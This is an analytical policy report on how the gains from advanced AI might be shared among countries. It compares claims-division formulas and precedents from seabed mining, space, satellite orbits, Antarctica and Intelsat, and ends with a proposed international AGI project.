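India's best claim to a share is its data. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025) reports that India generates about 20 percent of the world's data but has only 1 percent of data center capacity. An Indian government white paper gives the same figure for data but puts capacity at 3 percent, according to Storyboard18's *India's AI White Paper lays out plan to expand compute, data access* (2025). Since India also has 18 percent of the world's people, dividing the gains by data volume would give it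 almost the same share as dividing them by population. But volume is a poor guide to value, because an hour of video takes up more storage than a shelf of textbooks and may be less useful for training a model.

Chip supply gives Taiwan a claim far out of proportion to its size. Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, but it depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. South Korea is gaining ground as a supplier. Its AI-related exports rose 105 percent in a year, according to early 2026 figures in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

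Energy's contribution is easy to underestimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States and found that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of revenue. Doubling the price of power would reduce the project's lifetime value by $441 million, and a one-year delay would reduce it by about $550 million. A host country therefore mainly offers speed. A typical project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirati estimate predates any delays from the war with Iran.

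To turn these five contributions into one share per country, negotiators would have to decide how much weight to give each. If the gains would disappear were any one of the five missing, the Shapley value gives each a fifth, regardless of what it cost. Chipmakers would then get as much credit as all the investors who paid for the data centers. Other weights would be just as easy to defend. Between the United States and China, the United States has 96 percent of the investment and, if data follows population, 20 percent of the data. If only these two contributions counted, equal weights would give the United States 58 percent of the gains, and counting investment three times as heavily as data would give it 77 percent.

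### Who made a copied model?

A dispute over distillation shows how hard it would be to agree on contributions even for a single product. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way, and in September 2026 the US government made the same accusation.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American negotiator could argue that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A Chinese negotiator could reply that every developer uses distillation and that it is only one of several factors.

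Under a contribution rule, this disagreement would affect how much each country receives. Suppose Chinese models produce 100 units of value. The United States could claim most of the credit if distillation from American models accounts for 60 of those units, but China could claim most of it if distillation accounts for only 20. To measure distillation's contribution, someone would have to train the same models again without the American outputs. The best existing evidence is in American companies' usage logs and Chinese companies' training records, which neither side is likely to share.

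China would also have a counterclaim. American companies trained their models on text and research from all over the world, including China, usually without paying the authors. An American lawyer could reply that reading a public paper differs from breaking a contract with a supplier. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns who broke a rule, and a breach of contract usually leads to damages, not a permanent share of another country's income. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared knowledge weakens both countries' claims, since every model builds on work that neither government can claim.

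### When the claims add up to too much

If each party in the first table demanded its share under the rule that gives it the most, the United States would ask for 72 percent, China for 50, India for 30, the EU for 18 and everyone else for 84.5. Together they would claim about 255 percent of the total. Economists call this a claims problem, and they have several standard formulas for dividing an amount too small to satisfy everyone.

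Suppose two states agree to limit their new data centers to a combined 60 units of compute a year. State A had planned to build 75 units and State B had planned 50. The last column shows what happens if A falsely claims it had planned 100.

| Formula | A : B | A : B if A claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 : 30 | 30 : 30 |
| Proportional shares | 36 : 24 | 40 : 20 |
| Contested garment | 35 : 25 | 35 : 25 |
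| Equal losses | 42.5 : 17.5 | 55 : 5 |

Equal awards give both states the same amount, but neither gets more than it claimed. B would argue that both states are making the same promise and should have the same allowance. Proportional shares give each state the same fraction of its claim, here 60/125, or 48 percent, which is how bankruptcy courts usually treat creditors of the same rank. Equal losses take the same amount from each claim. The claims exceed the limit by 65 units, so each state gives up 32.5, and A could describe this as equal sacrifice.

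The contested-garment rule comes from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes that half belongs to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. They divide that half equally, so the first gets three quarters of the garment. In the data center example, B claims 50 of the 60 units and so concedes 10 to A. A claims more than 60 and concedes nothing. They split the remaining 50 equally, which gives A 35 units and B 25.

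In *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1985) extended this rule to any number of claimants by requiring each pair to divide its combined award by the original rule. They showed that the extended rule explains a set of estate divisions in the Talmud that had long puzzled scholars. The rule also limits the reward for exaggerating a claim. A gains nothing by claiming more than the full 60 units, although B could still increase its share to half by raising its claim from 50 to 60.

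If claims were based on planned construction, exaggeration would be a serious problem, because announcing a data center costs much less than building one. In the Federal Reserve's data, which omit China's plans for lack of information, the United States has 83 percent of existing capacity outside China. Its share falls to 54 percent if announced projects through 2030 also count. Countries that now have few chips would insist on counting plans, and would have a strong reason to announce more.

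The formulas calculate exact shares from the countries' claims, but they don't determine what those claims should be. A 75-unit claim might represent existing contracts, a government target or a number chosen for the negotiation. Bargainers in Gächter and Riedl's experiment held to claims that the money could no longer satisfy, and governments would probably defend theirs at least as stubbornly.

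### Which of these rules are obvious?

The table below scores each rule on the checklist for an obvious rule, assuming the parties are dividing a cash fund. Every rule would do worse on the third question if they were dividing chips, because the choice of unit matters more.

| Rule | Few simple rivals | Public data | Same answer if redescribed | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
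| One share per UN member | No | Yes | Yes | For votes more than money |
| Population | No | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| GDP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Installed compute | No | No | No | None |
| Need | No | Mostly | No | For aid |
| Contribution | No | No | No | Mainly in business |
| Claims formulas | No | Only if the claims are public | No | In bankruptcy |

An equal split scores best, but only if the two governments have already agreed that they are the only parties. Once other countries join, equality could mean an equal share per state, which will seem obvious to a small rich country, or an equal share per person, which will seem obvious to a large poor one.

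Dividing by GDP is the rule with the best precedent for paying large sums to many countries at once. In 2021 the IMF created reserve assets worth about $650 billion and distributed them in proportion to members' quotas, which depend partly on GDP. Governments could divide an AI fund the same way without inventing a formula, but the poorest countries would get the least, as they did in 2021.

The rules based on installed compute and contribution score worst on the checklist, but they favor the country with the most to give up. The United States might prefer a rule that nobody can verify to one that everyone can calculate because it would get a larger share. The checklist can identify the rules that both sides would notice, but a government that gets 4 percent under an obvious rule has good reason to keep looking for a less obvious one.

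## How did the rule for sharing deep-sea minerals fare?

States have already tried to agree on how to share a resource before anyone could exploit it. The resource was polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on the deep ocean floor, mostly beyond any country's waters. In the 1960s a few industrial countries seemed likely to start mining them soon, and everyone else stood to get nothing.

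### From a speech to a treaty

On November 1, 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should belong to all humanity and that an international agency should run it. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he acknowledged that the idea had caused "some astonishment, if not suspicion", and quoted a US congressman who wanted to know why Malta was behind it. Pardo expected the agency to take in about $6 billion a year by 1975 and spend most of it on poor countries.

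The UN General Assembly accepted the idea in its *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favor, but left the precise limits of the international area for later. Coastal states then spent the 1970s extending their own rights to 200 nautical miles from shore, which gave them most of the offshore oil and gas before governments agreed to share the rest. Pardo had assumed much narrower national limits in his forecast.

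Odunton (2012), then head of the agency that resulted, recalled that the negotiations after the speech lasted 15 years. They ended in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Part XI makes the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that it belongs to humanity as a whole. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the main consequences are that no state may claim sovereignty over the area, mining there must benefit everyone with particular regard to developing countries, and states must share the proceeds equitably. The 1979 Moon Agreement uses the same phrase, but the main space powers did not join it.

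The common heritage principle establishes who owns the resource but not what share anyone gets, so it is not an allocation rule. That helps explain how it could pass with no votes against it.

### How the sharing was supposed to work

The Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to license and supervise all mining in the area. Every country that joins the Convention is a member. An Assembly of all members sets general policy, and a Council of 36 makes most of the detailed decisions. Some Council seats go to large consumers of the metals, some to the biggest investors in seabed mining, and some to countries that export them from mines on land.

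The 1982 text gave developing countries a share in several ways:

- **A public mining company.** The Authority would have its own mining arm, called the Enterprise. Member states would pay for its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.
- **Technology transfer.** If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, private miners had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms.
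- **Production limits.** To protect countries with mines on land, the treaty capped seabed output for 25 years. Once mining was under way, the cap would rise by about 60 percent of the growth in world nickel demand.
- **Payments.** A miner would pay $1 million a year until production began. It could then pay 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent after that, or choose a lower royalty plus a share of its profits.

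A mine producing $500 million of metal a year would therefore have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. The Authority would then have divided the money among states, but nobody had written a formula for doing so.

### One site for the miner and one for everyone else

The Convention's most precise sharing rule concerns the sites themselves. A company that wants to explore for nodules must apply for an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data on both. The Authority then picks one part, which becomes a "reserved area" open only to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and the company gets the other. Two children can share a cake in a similar way if one cuts and the other chooses.

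The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to agree on what the nodules are worth. Suppose a company divides its find into a site worth 60 and a site worth 40. If the Authority can tell which is better, it takes that site and leaves the company with 40. If the Authority cannot tell and picks at random, the company gets 50 on average, the same as from an even division. An uneven division benefits the company only if it can steer the Authority toward the worse site more than half the time, perhaps by slanting the survey data.

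But even when the two sites are equal in value, the Enterprise can't use one as a mining company can, because it has never had ships or engineers. Developing countries have mostly used reserved areas by sponsoring foreign companies. Nauru and Tonga, for example, each sponsor a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The subsidiaries hold exploration rights in areas that earlier applicants had given up. The sponsors receive fees and some influence, but the company would get the metal.

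The Authority has also made the procedure less common. Its 2010 and 2012 rules for other kinds of deposit let an applicant offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a second site.

### Why the United States refused

In 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would not sign. He accepted most of the treaty, including its rules on navigation, but rejected the part on seabed mining.

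American companies would have had to sell technology to a competitor that their own government was helping to finance. The production cap could have kept them from mining at all. The United States would have paid the largest share of the costs without a guaranteed seat on the Council. After a review 15 years into commercial mining, three quarters of the member states could have changed the mining rules for everyone, so the United States might have been bound by terms the Senate had never approved.

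The United States already had an alternative in a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters on the theory that anyone may mine there, just as anyone may fish. Even this law taxed seabed minerals to build a fund for sharing with other countries, but the tax expired in 1990 without raising any money because there was no mining to tax. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign the Convention, and several industrial countries agreed to respect one another's mining sites.

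The negotiators had foreseen the difficulty. A United Nations paper from the treaty conference acknowledges that the distribution of mining technology is "neither equitable nor entirely within the power of the Authority", and that the Authority would need some special relationship with those who had the technology. The final treaty tried to force them into one. By late 1993, 60 countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They were about to become responsible for an expensive organization that none of the main mining powers would help fund.

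### What the 1994 agreement removed

Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules before the Convention took effect. The 1994 Implementation Agreement formally explains how to apply Part XI, but in practice it replaced much of that part.

| | 1982 Convention | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise | Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
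| Production | Capped | No cap, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | Authority sets rates similar to those for mines on land |
| Changing the rules | Three quarters of members can bind all | That power no longer applies |
| Council | No guaranteed US seat | Seat for the largest economy, and groups of members can block decisions |
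| Reserved areas | Yes | Yes |
| Equitable sharing | Yes, with no formula | Yes, with no formula |

Almost every provision that would have made the industrial countries give up money or control disappeared. The principle of common heritage survived, and so did reserved areas, which only require a miner to give up a second site that it did not plan to use right away.

The changes worked for most of the holdouts. Germany joined in 1994, China, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The Authority now has 172 members including the European Union, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States has not joined. Joining would require the support of two thirds of the Senate, which has never voted on the treaty. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block it. When members elected Italy to the Council in July 2026, they did so on the understanding that Italy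 would give up its seat if the United States joined.

### The search for a formula

Because no mines were operating, the Authority had little reason to hurry to decide how to divide revenue. Its Finance Committee eventually asked for a study with suggested criteria (International Seabed Authority, 2023). A later report set out three formulas, and the Authority put a model online so that any member could compare what it would get under each, according to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*. This openness is admirable, but governments can also use the model to work out which formula to argue for.

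The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020) tests how the results change with η (eta), which in welfare economics usually measures how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and if η is 2, four times as much.

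A simple formula of this type multiplies a country's share of world population by

(world average income / the country's average income)^η.

The table applies it to the population and purchasing-power figures used earlier for the United States, China and India, as if only those three shared the money. The American row is hypothetical because the United States is not a member.

| Share of the total (percent) | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
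|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| China | 43.8 | 27.3 | 13.4 |
| India | 45.5 | 70.5 | 86.2 |

China and India have almost the same population, so they get similar amounts when income doesn't matter. When η is 2, India gets more than six times as much as China. Two governments could agree that population and income should both count and still disagree widely about each country's share, because official statistics don't provide a correct value for η.

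The 2020 report also considers a formula based on a geometric mean, a kind of average that softens extremes, and a version that pays only countries with below-average incomes. A geometric mean could help with the choice between equal shares for each state and shares based on population. India has roughly 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. The geometric mean of the two rules would give India about 370 times as much as Tuvalu, which both countries could at least call a compromise.

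Some members would rather avoid direct payments. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a paper by Cooper, a consultant to the Authority, describes a fund to replace them. With a fund, members would have to argue over projects instead of national percentages. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity, warned at the July 2026 meeting that applying for a grant may feel very different from receiving money that belongs to a country by right. Costa Rica, Brazil and others want the Authority to study every option and settle the rules before mining begins. The Finance Committee is due to present a comparison in 2027.

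### Very little to share

The sums may be too small to justify the effort. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026) examined the Finance Committee's proposals from 2022 to 2025 in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* and doubted that they would produce material benefits. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining and commissioned the analysis, says that even with six mines operating from the early 2030s, the amounts reaching governments would barely register in national accounts.

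The conservation group Oceans North told the Authority's Council about a second estimate, from a model in which mines on land lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. Even $1.9 billion would be only about 23 cents per person worldwide. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The 1994 agreement promises help to developing countries whose mines suffer, so compensation could use up the Authority's revenue before any was divided under a sharing formula.

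### The American route around the Authority

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining in US and international waters. For international waters, the order relied on the 1980 law, which had hardly been used for decades. A few weeks earlier, The Metals Company had announced that its American subsidiary would apply for a US permit. The company is seeking rights to many of the areas that its other subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

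Other companies followed. The main nodule field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Companies have sought or received US rights there to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Some of these claims overlap. Others cover about 80,000 square kilometers (nearly the size of Austria) of reserved areas, the halves that earlier applicants gave up for the benefit of developing countries.

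The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, had moved quickly but had not announced a decision on The Metals Company's permit as of early December 2026. NOAA certified the company's exploration application earlier in the year, and two conservation groups sued because the agency had not released the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). On December 4, a second company, Deep Sea Minerals (2026), announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

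The US government has awarded its first exploration leases in its own waters, where the common heritage principle does not apply. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

At the Authority's July meetings, France called any mining outside the Authority a violation of international law. China said that plans for such mining undermine the Authority, and Russia urged the United States to join the Convention. The American delegation replied that the mining rules are a contract among the countries that signed, and that other countries keep the older freedom of the high seas. Members discussed asking an international tribunal whether the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law, which would bind even countries outside the Convention,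 but they could not agree on whether to ask or how to word the question.

The Authority's response to The Metals Company has been cautious. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the firm's subsidiaries were breaking their contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the tribunal, which let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect due process. Meanwhile, the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract for five years.

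The Authority also hasn't finished its own rules. It has worked on a mining code since 2014 but missed its latest target, the end of 2026, and benefit sharing is among the unresolved issues. Talks resume in March 2027. In 2021, Nauru used a treaty provision to demand that the code be finished within two years, but it wasn't. Now 46 countries want a pause or a ban on mining. Leticia Carvalho, who heads the Authority, has argued that a finished code would make the American route less attractive to companies, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. The delay has helped the Americans' case, since they can point out that no one has been able to get a mining permit anywhere else.

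### Did the principle fail or last?

One reading of this history is that common heritage failed because its drafters ignored the countries with the technology. The 1982 rules fit that reading well. Developing countries had the votes to write them but could not make anyone invest on those terms, and in 1994 they gave up most of what they had won.

It is a weaker explanation of what happened after 1994. By then the treaty met most of Reagan's objections, and nearly every other country with seabed technology joined. The United States stayed out because a third of the Senate could block the treaty, and some senators objected to any international body with authority over American companies. More generous terms might not have changed their minds. An AI agreement that took the form of a treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

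Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, with or without the Authority's consent. Defenders of the principle can point to its near-universal membership and to the absence of unauthorized commercial mining. But for most of this period metal prices were too low and the technology too immature, so for decades members gave up very little by respecting the rule.

The Metals Company's conduct is better evidence, because the company has money at stake. It turned to Washington as soon as that route looked faster, which suggests that wide consent to a rule was not enough to stop a firm from going around it when it could get a permit elsewhere. Yet the company also fought to keep its contracts with the Authority, so it apparently still values international recognition. Greenpeace argues that those contracts keep rivals from claiming the same sites. A US permit can't do that, because it doesn't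 bind Chinese or European miners.

Governments agreed on common heritage without settling each country's share, which they could put off because there was no revenue to divide. AI companies are already earning large sums, so a promise to share the gains equitably would immediately lead to demands for specific figures. Broad support would also count for less without the leading powers, since a sharing agreement that every country except the United States had joined would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

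## How have states divided outer space, satellite orbits and Antarctica?

The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature in 1967, has no rule about proceeds, whereas the seabed treaty provided for an equitable division of them.

### A treaty without shares

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. It also leaves every state free to go there. Article II bars any country from making space, the moon or a planet part of its territory, whether by claiming, using or occupying it.

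Article II therefore treats all states equally by giving none of them territory in space. Applying this rule requires no formula or data, and 118 states had accepted it by October 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty*. They include the United States, Russia and China, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the treaty a foundation of space law.

In *Is space a Global Common?*, Martinez and Johnson (2026) attribute early support for treating space as a commons partly to uncertainty about which superpower would win the space race. Each superpower gave up the chance to own the moon, and in return no longer had to fear that the other would own it. The bargain resembles the insurance in Forethought's race model, except that each side accepted none of the prize instead of half.

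Article I is harder to apply. Suppose a company brings back $1 billion worth of metal from an asteroid. The article could mean that the company owes other countries nothing, because they were equally free to go, or that it owes them something, though the treaty provides no way to work out how much. In *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space*, Freeman (2025) writes that the superpowers stressed the freedom to use space, while many other governments read the article as a commitment to make sure that everyone could. Martinez and Johnson take the narrower view, pointing out that the treaty calls the exploration and use of space, rather than space itself, "the province of all mankind".

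### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised to set up an international system to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible, but they have never done so. Only 18 states ratified the agreement, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in 2024 left 17. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Martinez and Johnson also cite a 2023 study of space cooperation agreements by Pic and colleagues, which found that richer countries were less likely to use the language of the commons.

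The United States instead passed a law in 2015 that entitles Americans to keep any resource they recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of nonbinding principles for civil space exploration. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The accords had 61 signatories in April 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Uzbekistan became the 77th on October 19, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026).

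Defenders of this position compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches but not the sea. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, objects that extraction implies ownership or a license to extract, while the treaty forbids appropriation "by means of use". It adds that there would be no clear legal basis for deciding between an American and a Chinese company that wanted the same site.

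The fishing comparison is also weaker for a scarce deposit, such as a patch of ice at the moon's south pole, because the ice does not replenish itself as fish do. The accords provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. Critics cited by Freeman worry that these zones could effectively become territory. In practice, the first country to reach a good site might get most of the benefits of owning it.

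China is among the critics, and its state media quoted a military expert who compared the accords to European colonizers' enclosure of land. A 2011 law largely bars NASA from working with Chinese government bodies, so China could not easily have joined the talks anyway. China is planning a lunar research station with Russia. According to China Daily, it has signed cooperation agreements on the station with 17 countries and international organizations.

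China and the United States have swapped positions on whether space is a "global commons". China used to reject the term as a cover for American dominance, while the United States accepted it. In 2020, President Trump stated in an order that the United States does not view space as a global commons, and by 2024 China's ambassador to the UN was calling it one. Freeman suggests that China saw a chance to present itself as the defender of universal access. But China has not joined the Moon Agreement, so it has not accepted a duty to share what it mines. Since both governments changed position within a few years, their current support for a principle of AI sharing may be a poor guide to what they would accept later.

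States do not appear close to agreeing on a binding rule for space resources. At the April 2026 meeting, the American delegation argued that no further binding agreements were needed. Greece suggested that the committee draw on three older systems: the seabed authority, the rules for satellite frequencies and the regime for Antarctica.

### Two rules for the same orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to stand still from the ground and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites in this geostationary orbit that use the same frequencies and serve the same region have to stay a few degrees apart to avoid interference, so good positions are limited.

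The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, originally allocated orbital positions and radio frequencies by a rule it calls "first come, first served". A state announces its planned satellite, negotiates with any state whose satellites might suffer interference, and gains its right by using the position and frequencies. The argument for the rule is that it is efficient, because no position is kept empty for a country that has no satellite to put there.

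Countries without satellites saw that the best positions in geostationary orbit might be taken before they could afford to use one. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it, not covered by Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

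This rule was easy to calculate, but it appealed to almost nobody else. It would have given Ecuador a valuable piece of orbit and Bolivia nothing. The countries that had satellites ignored it. Colombia has not dropped its claim, and restated it in April 2024 when it ratified the Outer Space Treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*.

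A less radical demand was more successful. In 1979 an ITU conference called for a later conference to "guarantee in practice" equitable access to the orbit for all countries. In 1988 governments adopted a plan for satellites that carry telephone calls and data. It gave each country at least one orbital position for serving its own territory and, according to the ITU, the same 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, whatever the country's size. Separate conferences in 1977 and 1983 had already planned positions for broadcasting satellites.

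Equal allotments constrain powerful states less than they appear to, because the plans cover only certain frequency bands and the old rule still applies in most others. The states with satellites gave up some room they might have used later, but kept a rule that favored them for the rest. ITU training slides present both systems, the old rule for "actual requirements" and the allotments to "plan for future use".

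The first-come, first-served rule has produced many satellites, but most of the benefit has gone to those who could launch early. When the Stimson Center counted about 11,300 satellites in low orbit, half belonged to the US government or American companies. The rule has also rewarded speculation. In the late 1980s Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, claimed 16 geostationary positions, kept six after other countries objected, and rented them out to foreign companies. States must now put a satellite into use within seven years of announcing it, which limits such claims but does not end them.

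The allotment plans have the opposite weakness: many countries have never used their positions. The right to a position does not come with money for a satellite. An unused allotment can also lose value as other countries' systems in the same bands cause more interference. At a 2023 conference, 41 national administrations obtained new assignments in the plans, according to the ITU. Governments also agreed that anyone whose system would degrade a planned position beyond a set tolerance must first get the affected country's explicit consent. Before that, a country could lose protection by failing to answer a notice in time.

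A guaranteed allotment of AI chips would likewise be of little use to a country without the electricity and engineers to run them, unless it could rent them out as Tonga did with its orbital positions. The chips would also lose value much faster than orbital positions, because better designs would make them obsolete.

### Antarctica, where nobody divided anything

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British party to drive it away. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

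Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without settling the existing claims to territory there. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim and none has to recognize anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, countries can't make new claims or enlarge old ones, and nothing they do in Antarctica strengthens or weakens their legal position. The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and lets the main participants inspect each other's stations.

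Under the Antarctic Treaty, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its territorial claim, which removes much of the incentive to occupy land. Some incentive remains because a country with stations on the ground would be better placed if the treaty collapsed, and several claimants have kept stations partly for that reason. AI negotiators could similarly agree that data centers built after a certain date will not count toward any state's share. That would stop states from building them to claim more. But unlike an Antarctic research station, a data center makes its owner stronger even while claims are frozen.

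The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, but from 1991, 30 years after it took effect, any country with a vote at its meetings could call a conference to review it. If an amendment approved at that conference did not take effect within two years, any party could give notice and leave two years later. A government that signed could therefore tell its public that it had postponed its claim, not surrendered it. It also avoided committing itself permanently when nobody knew the continent's value.

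No country has called a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty. In 1991 the voting members instead signed a protocol banning mining, with its own review clause that applies from 2048. The United States had objected to a draft that would have made the ban very hard to lift, and signed after the others agreed to let it withdraw if an agreed amendment failed to take effect. This is fairly good evidence that a right to withdraw can persuade a powerful state to accept a limit. It is weaker evidence that the limit will hold when respecting it means giving up something valuable, because mining in Antarctica has never looked profitable.

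### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, had something valuable to divide from the start. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received returns on their investment. Their shares and votes were based on how much they used the system.

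Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that Intelsat first estimated use from international telephone traffic and gave the United States, the heaviest user, 60.1 percent of the votes. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers also counted, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam. That share would shrink as new members joined, but it could never fall below 50.5 percent.

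The allies had some protection because fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

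The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had the technology, and Comsat, the private company it created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors. But Washington wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, and a jointly owned system served that aim better than an American monopoly. The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system but realized that they couldn't.

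They accepted the terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one, and everybody expected its technological lead to narrow by then. Talks began in 1969, and new rules took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the network, and ended Comsat's management of it after a transition. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

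Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. The Soviet Union set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001, when it faced growing competition and Washington no longer had a Cold War reason to support it.

### What the leading states gave up

| Arrangement | United States | China | What the strongest members gave up |
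|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | In | In | Territory in space |
| Moon Agreement | Out | Out | Nothing, since none joined |
| Artemis Accords | In | Out | Very little |
| Orbits, first come first served | In | In | The freedom to disregard earlier users |
| Orbits, allotment plans | In | In | Some frequencies and positions |
| Antarctic Treaty | In | In since 1983 | New claims, military bases and, later, mining |
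| Intelsat | In | In from 1977 | For the US, its majority of the votes after nine years |

The leading powers accepted equal treatment most readily when it applied to things they could not yet use. They refused the Moon Agreement, which could have made them share the proceeds of mining. Intelsat is the one case in which the strongest state gave up control of a system that was already working. That state had agreed to do so in advance, and its allies gained most from the change.

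### Copying Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the system, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

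| Who gets the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, equally per country | 5% |
| Countries in good standing, by population | 5% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries would vote according to their equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. Countries that trained frontier models without permission or attacked members would lose their good standing and all trade related to AI. The proposal concedes that so small a group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world,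 but argues that nothing broader may be feasible.

The 10 percent for countries in good standing combines both rules, with half divided equally among states and half divided by population. If every UN member qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity. In Forethought's own race model, China would accept even that share at 70:30 odds. But the model includes only resources, and under this proposal China would also have to stop its most advanced program while its rival held a majority of the votes.

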